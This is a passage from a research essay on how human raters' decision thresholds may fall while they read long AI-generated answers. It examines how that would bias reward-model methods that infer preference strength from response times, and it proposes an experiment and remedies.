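With v = 0.5 and both thresholds at 1.5, 18% of flawed answers pass. If a reader is still undecided after a long time, and by then needs only 0.5 to approve but still 1.5 to reject, a flawed answer has a 54% chance of passing from that point, while a sound one has only a 10% chance of rejection. The reader makes more mistakes overall, and most of them are approvals of flawed answers.

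The longer an answer is, the more of it people read after their approval threshold has dropped. They may also approve it before they reach any error, which can happen even with a fixed threshold if the first half is convincing enough.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes a similar tendency with signal detection theory, which separates a person's general leaning towards one response from their ability to tell good cases from bad. It counts following correct AI advice as a hit and following incorrect advice as a false alarm. If approving a good answer is likewise a hit and approving a bad one a false alarm, hits in the example above rise from 82% to 90% and false alarms from 18% to 54%. The standard formulas would show a strong leaning towards acceptance, but also a drop of about a third in the reader's ability to tell good answers from bad, even though the drift rate never changed. The formulas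 also leave out time, so they cannot show whether the reader was lenient from the start or became lenient while reading.

### When the last passages count most

Urgency gating makes a different prediction because early evidence fades. With Cisek's time constants of 100 to 250 milliseconds, a reader's verdict would depend on the last few words, which is implausible. A version for long texts would need evidence to fade much more slowly, and nobody has estimated that rate.

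Suppose the time constant is one minute and the reader gives a verdict after ten minutes. An error they noticed at minute nine keeps 37% of its original weight, one from minute five keeps 0.7%, and one from minute one keeps about 0.01%. With a falling threshold and a perfect memory, all three errors would count in full.

If the rater reads answer A and then answer B, urgency gating predicts that the end of B will dominate the choice. A strong ending would favor B, and a late mistake would favor A. Reversing the order should therefore change many verdicts on close pairs. However, written answers stay on the screen, so a rater can refresh early evidence by rereading a passage or checking notes.

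If late passages influenced verdicts more than early ones, that would show that evidence leaks away, but not that urgency grows. To measure this influence, researchers would have to randomize where the important passages go. They could not measure it by looking backwards from the verdict. In any accumulation model, the last piece of evidence before a decision tends to favor the chosen answer because it carried the total over the threshold.

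### How researchers infer strength of preference from speed

Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a program that learns from people's comparisons of answers to predict which ones they prefer. Each comparison shows which answer the rater preferred but not by how much. The main methods for estimating the strength of a preference from the rater's speed assume a constant decision threshold.

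Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, count a choice of the first option as +1 and a choice of the second as −1, then divide the average choice by the mean decision time. With a fixed threshold, the tanh(vb) terms cancel, which leaves

average choice / mean decision time = v/b

Here v is the difference in how much the person values the two options. With b = 1, this gives:

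| Strength of preference v | Chooses the preferred option | Mean decision time | Average choice divided by time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 | 1 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.48 | 2 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 | 3 |

When the preference rises from 2 to 3, the choices hardly change but the decision time drops by about 30%. Decision time is therefore most informative when the preference is strong. Li and colleagues use this in a program that tries to find a person's favorite option within a limited total time by having them choose between pairs. It estimates how much the person values each feature, so data from one pair also helps with others.

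Sawarni and colleagues adapt the idea to reward models trained on existing comparisons. The simple ratio is fragile because any error in the predicted decision time for a pair directly affects the estimated preference. They therefore make rough estimates of the preferences and of the expected time for each pair, then fit the preferences again with a formula that makes small errors in those estimates nearly cancel out.

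The method of Echenique and colleagues estimates the average preference of raters whose preferences may differ. Each rater can be anonymous and contribute only one comparison. The method gives faster votes more weight. When the threshold is 1, a vote after 0.25 units of time counts as a preference of 3.0, one after 0.5 units as 1.0, and one after a full unit as about 0.16. A vote after two units counts for almost nothing. If the model is right, the average of these weighted votes is an unbiased estimate of the average preference.

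Votes alone can mislead. If one person strongly prefers A and two weakly prefer B, a program that uses only the votes may favor B even if A has the higher average value.

### What fails if the threshold falls

For a given drift rate, a rater's choice is independent of response time if the threshold is constant, but if the threshold falls, the slowest verdicts are the least accurate.

Echenique and colleagues use this independence to prove that their estimate is unbiased, so a falling threshold undermines the proof. Li and colleagues use it only to work out the margin of error. If slow choices are less consistent than quick ones, their formula leaves out a source of error, and the estimates may look more precise than they are.

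The ratio of average choice to average time fails for another reason. A falling threshold has no single height b, so the ratio equals v divided by a weighted average of the threshold's heights at the moments when decisions ended.

Strong preferences end decisions early, when the threshold is high, so the method divides them by a larger number than weak ones. Suppose the average threshold is 1.25 for pairs with a preference of 2 and 1.1 for pairs with a preference of 0.5. The estimates are then 1.6 and 0.45, so a fourfold difference looks like a 3.5-fold one.

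This error is modest. If one person uses the same falling threshold for every pair, a stronger preference still makes them both faster and more consistent, so a program that only ranks pairs by strength would lose little accuracy. The error has a greater effect on a program that averages preferences across people, because the average depends on how much stronger one person's preference is than another's.

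Sawarni's two-stage method does not remove this error. It protects against mistakes in predicting how long a pair takes, but even perfect predictions would give the wrong ratio if the threshold fell.

### When raters have different thresholds

The papers discuss thresholds that differ between people more than thresholds that change during a decision. Sawarni and colleagues set the threshold to 1 in their main analysis. They show that when the threshold is unknown, a program can still learn the preferences up to a common scale, which is enough to rank answers. In simulations with thresholds from 0.5 to 2.5, the average squared error of their method rose from 9.3 to 10.1, while that of a method using choices alone rose from 13.1 to 20.2. But each simulation used one constant threshold.

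Li and colleagues mention Fudenberg's theory, in which the threshold falls with time, but do not include it in their method. They expect response times to be unreliable with online workers, whose attention may wander, and suggest using eye tracking to detect when someone was not concentrating.

Echenique and colleagues assume that all raters share one unknown threshold, which their method estimates mainly from the fastest responses. They prove that if thresholds differ, the estimate approaches the lowest one in the group as the data grow. This could badly distort the result if, for example, most raters have a threshold of 1.5 but a few hasty ones have 0.5. A careful rater's vote after one unit of time should count as a preference of about 0.8, but with an estimated threshold near 0.5 it would count for almost nothing.

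They note that the error is small when thresholds are close together, and suggest estimating a separate threshold for each known group, such as people using the same interface. Grouping verdicts by session could also help if raters become less careful when tired. Grouping would not correct for a threshold that falls during each verdict. The fastest responses would reflect the threshold's starting height, and the method would tend to overstate weak preferences, because those decisions would end sooner than if the threshold had stayed at that height.

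### What the methods have shown on real data

Most of the tests could not have revealed a problem with falling thresholds, because they used simulated people whose thresholds were constant. Li and colleagues took three datasets of human choices, published between 2010 and 2018, before people compared long AI answers. They fitted a constant-threshold model to each participant and generated new choices and response times from that model. Their method beat those that used choices alone.

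Sawarni and colleagues tested their method on a dataset of about 500,000 AI-generated images. They used an existing program's scores as the true preferences and simulated both the choices and the response times. Sun and colleagues prove that choices alone are not enough for a reward model to adapt to every new kind of user, and that adding response times can make this possible if the threshold is constant.

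Echenique and colleagues used real response times from 13,793 choices between money now and more money later. They measured how closely the estimated preferences matched the average of the participants' individual preferences, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Their method scored about 0.998, compared with 0.993 to 0.994 for choices alone, so response times contain some useful information, but the improvement was small.

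The most relevant test, by Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) in *ResponseRank*, found no benefit from using the speed of people's choices. The dataset came from 227 people who compared answers from language models. The method ranks each person's comparisons from fastest to slowest and assumes only that faster choices usually mean stronger preferences, without using a diffusion model. A falling threshold need not violate that assumption, as long as it falls in the same way for all the comparisons in a ranking.

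In simulations, including some that used a diffusion model, the method needed 61 to 83% as much data as one that used choices alone. It performed poorly with real response times. When Kaufmann and colleagues measured the strength of a preference by how many raters agreed, the reward model improved by 3 percentage points on a separate benchmark. They suggest that the times were misleading because raters also had to explain their choices and score several qualities. A falling threshold is unlikely to be the main reason, since it should mostly preserve the ranking. For long answers, the time raters spend reading and explaining their choices may be a bigger problem than the shape of their threshold.

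### A test on raters

An experiment could measure the threshold in this setting by controlling the evidence in the answers. Researchers would take pairs of correct answers and plant more errors in one than in the other, so they would know which was better. The answers would range from about 500 to 6,000 words. The same errors would appear near the beginning for some raters and near the end for others.

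The errors would have to be equally easy to find. In a pilot study, other people could read only the paragraph containing each error, and the researchers would keep the errors with similar detection rates. They would then compare quick and slow verdicts on pairs of matched difficulty.

The software would record which paragraphs each rater had on the screen and for how long. This would distinguish raters who never reached an error from those who read past it or gave it little weight. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) supports this kind of logging with a mathematical model of people who receive AI advice and then decide how much more to find out. Advice can make further checking seem unnecessary before it is accurate enough to replace that checking. If raters saw an AI-written summary or score beside each answer, they might stop early for a sensible reason, even with a constant threshold.

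Before each pair, a display would show how many other pairs were waiting, a number set at random. The researchers would need to make the queue matter to raters, for example by paying a bonus for clearing it as well as for being right. They would also repeat some pairs in a later session and reverse their order, as Ghafouri and colleagues recommend, to find raters whose preferences were unstable.

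In some blocks, each person would stop reading whenever they were ready to give a verdict, which tests the threshold. In others, they would have to read both answers in full first, which tests memory. The full-reading blocks are necessary because, when people can stop early, those who reach a late error are mostly those who were still undecided, and they may differ from everyone else.

| View | Difference in errors seen before a voluntary verdict | Early and late errors after a full reading |
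|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | Equally large in quick and slow verdicts | Count equally |
| Falling threshold | Smaller in slow verdicts | Count equally |
| Urgency gating | Smaller in slow verdicts, and mostly from recent passages | Late errors count more |

A longer queue should reduce the required difference under all three views, so a general speed-up would not favor any of them. It would suggest that the threshold falls more steeply during each verdict only if slow verdicts shortened by a larger proportion than fast ones.

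The experiment would be expensive but feasible. Researchers would need about 75 quick verdicts and 75 slow ones to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in accuracy from 82% to 62%. At six minutes each, that is 15 hours of work. Detecting a drop to 72% would take about 275 of each, or 55 hours. These figures hold only if verdicts are independent, so an experiment in which each rater judges many pairs would need more. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* shows that ordinary annotation software can record times for verdicts that take minutes. Its readers had to choose one story even when they had no preference, so a better test would also let raters say that they could not decide.

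### Remedies for unreliable verdicts

If the threshold falls within each verdict, splitting a long answer into sections and judging each one separately should help. In the first example, a rater who gave a verdict every 2.5 minutes would never have a threshold below 1.25, provided it returned to 1.5 for each new section. Splitting should also help if early evidence fades, because the rater records a judgement before forgetting the reasons for it. It would help less if the rater had a fixed threshold and a good memory, although it could stop them from skipping the end. But sections can contradict each other, so someone still has to check the whole answer.

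Sending cases with slow verdicts to a second reader makes sense even if the threshold is fixed, since slow cases tend to be hard. But a second hurried reader adds only a little. If two people are each right 62% of the time and make independent mistakes, they disagree on 47% of cases, and when they agree they are right 73% of the time. The second reader should therefore have enough time to use a high threshold and should not see the first verdict. A third reader could settle disagreements.

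If readers tend to approve answers when in doubt, they also need a way to say that they are unsure. An undecided case could then go to a second reader instead of passing by default.

Shorter sessions have the weakest support. They would help if tired people start each case with a lower threshold, but the laboratory effect was small and the study of nurses found no clear decline over a shift. Shorter sessions also would not stop a threshold from falling during a single long comparison.
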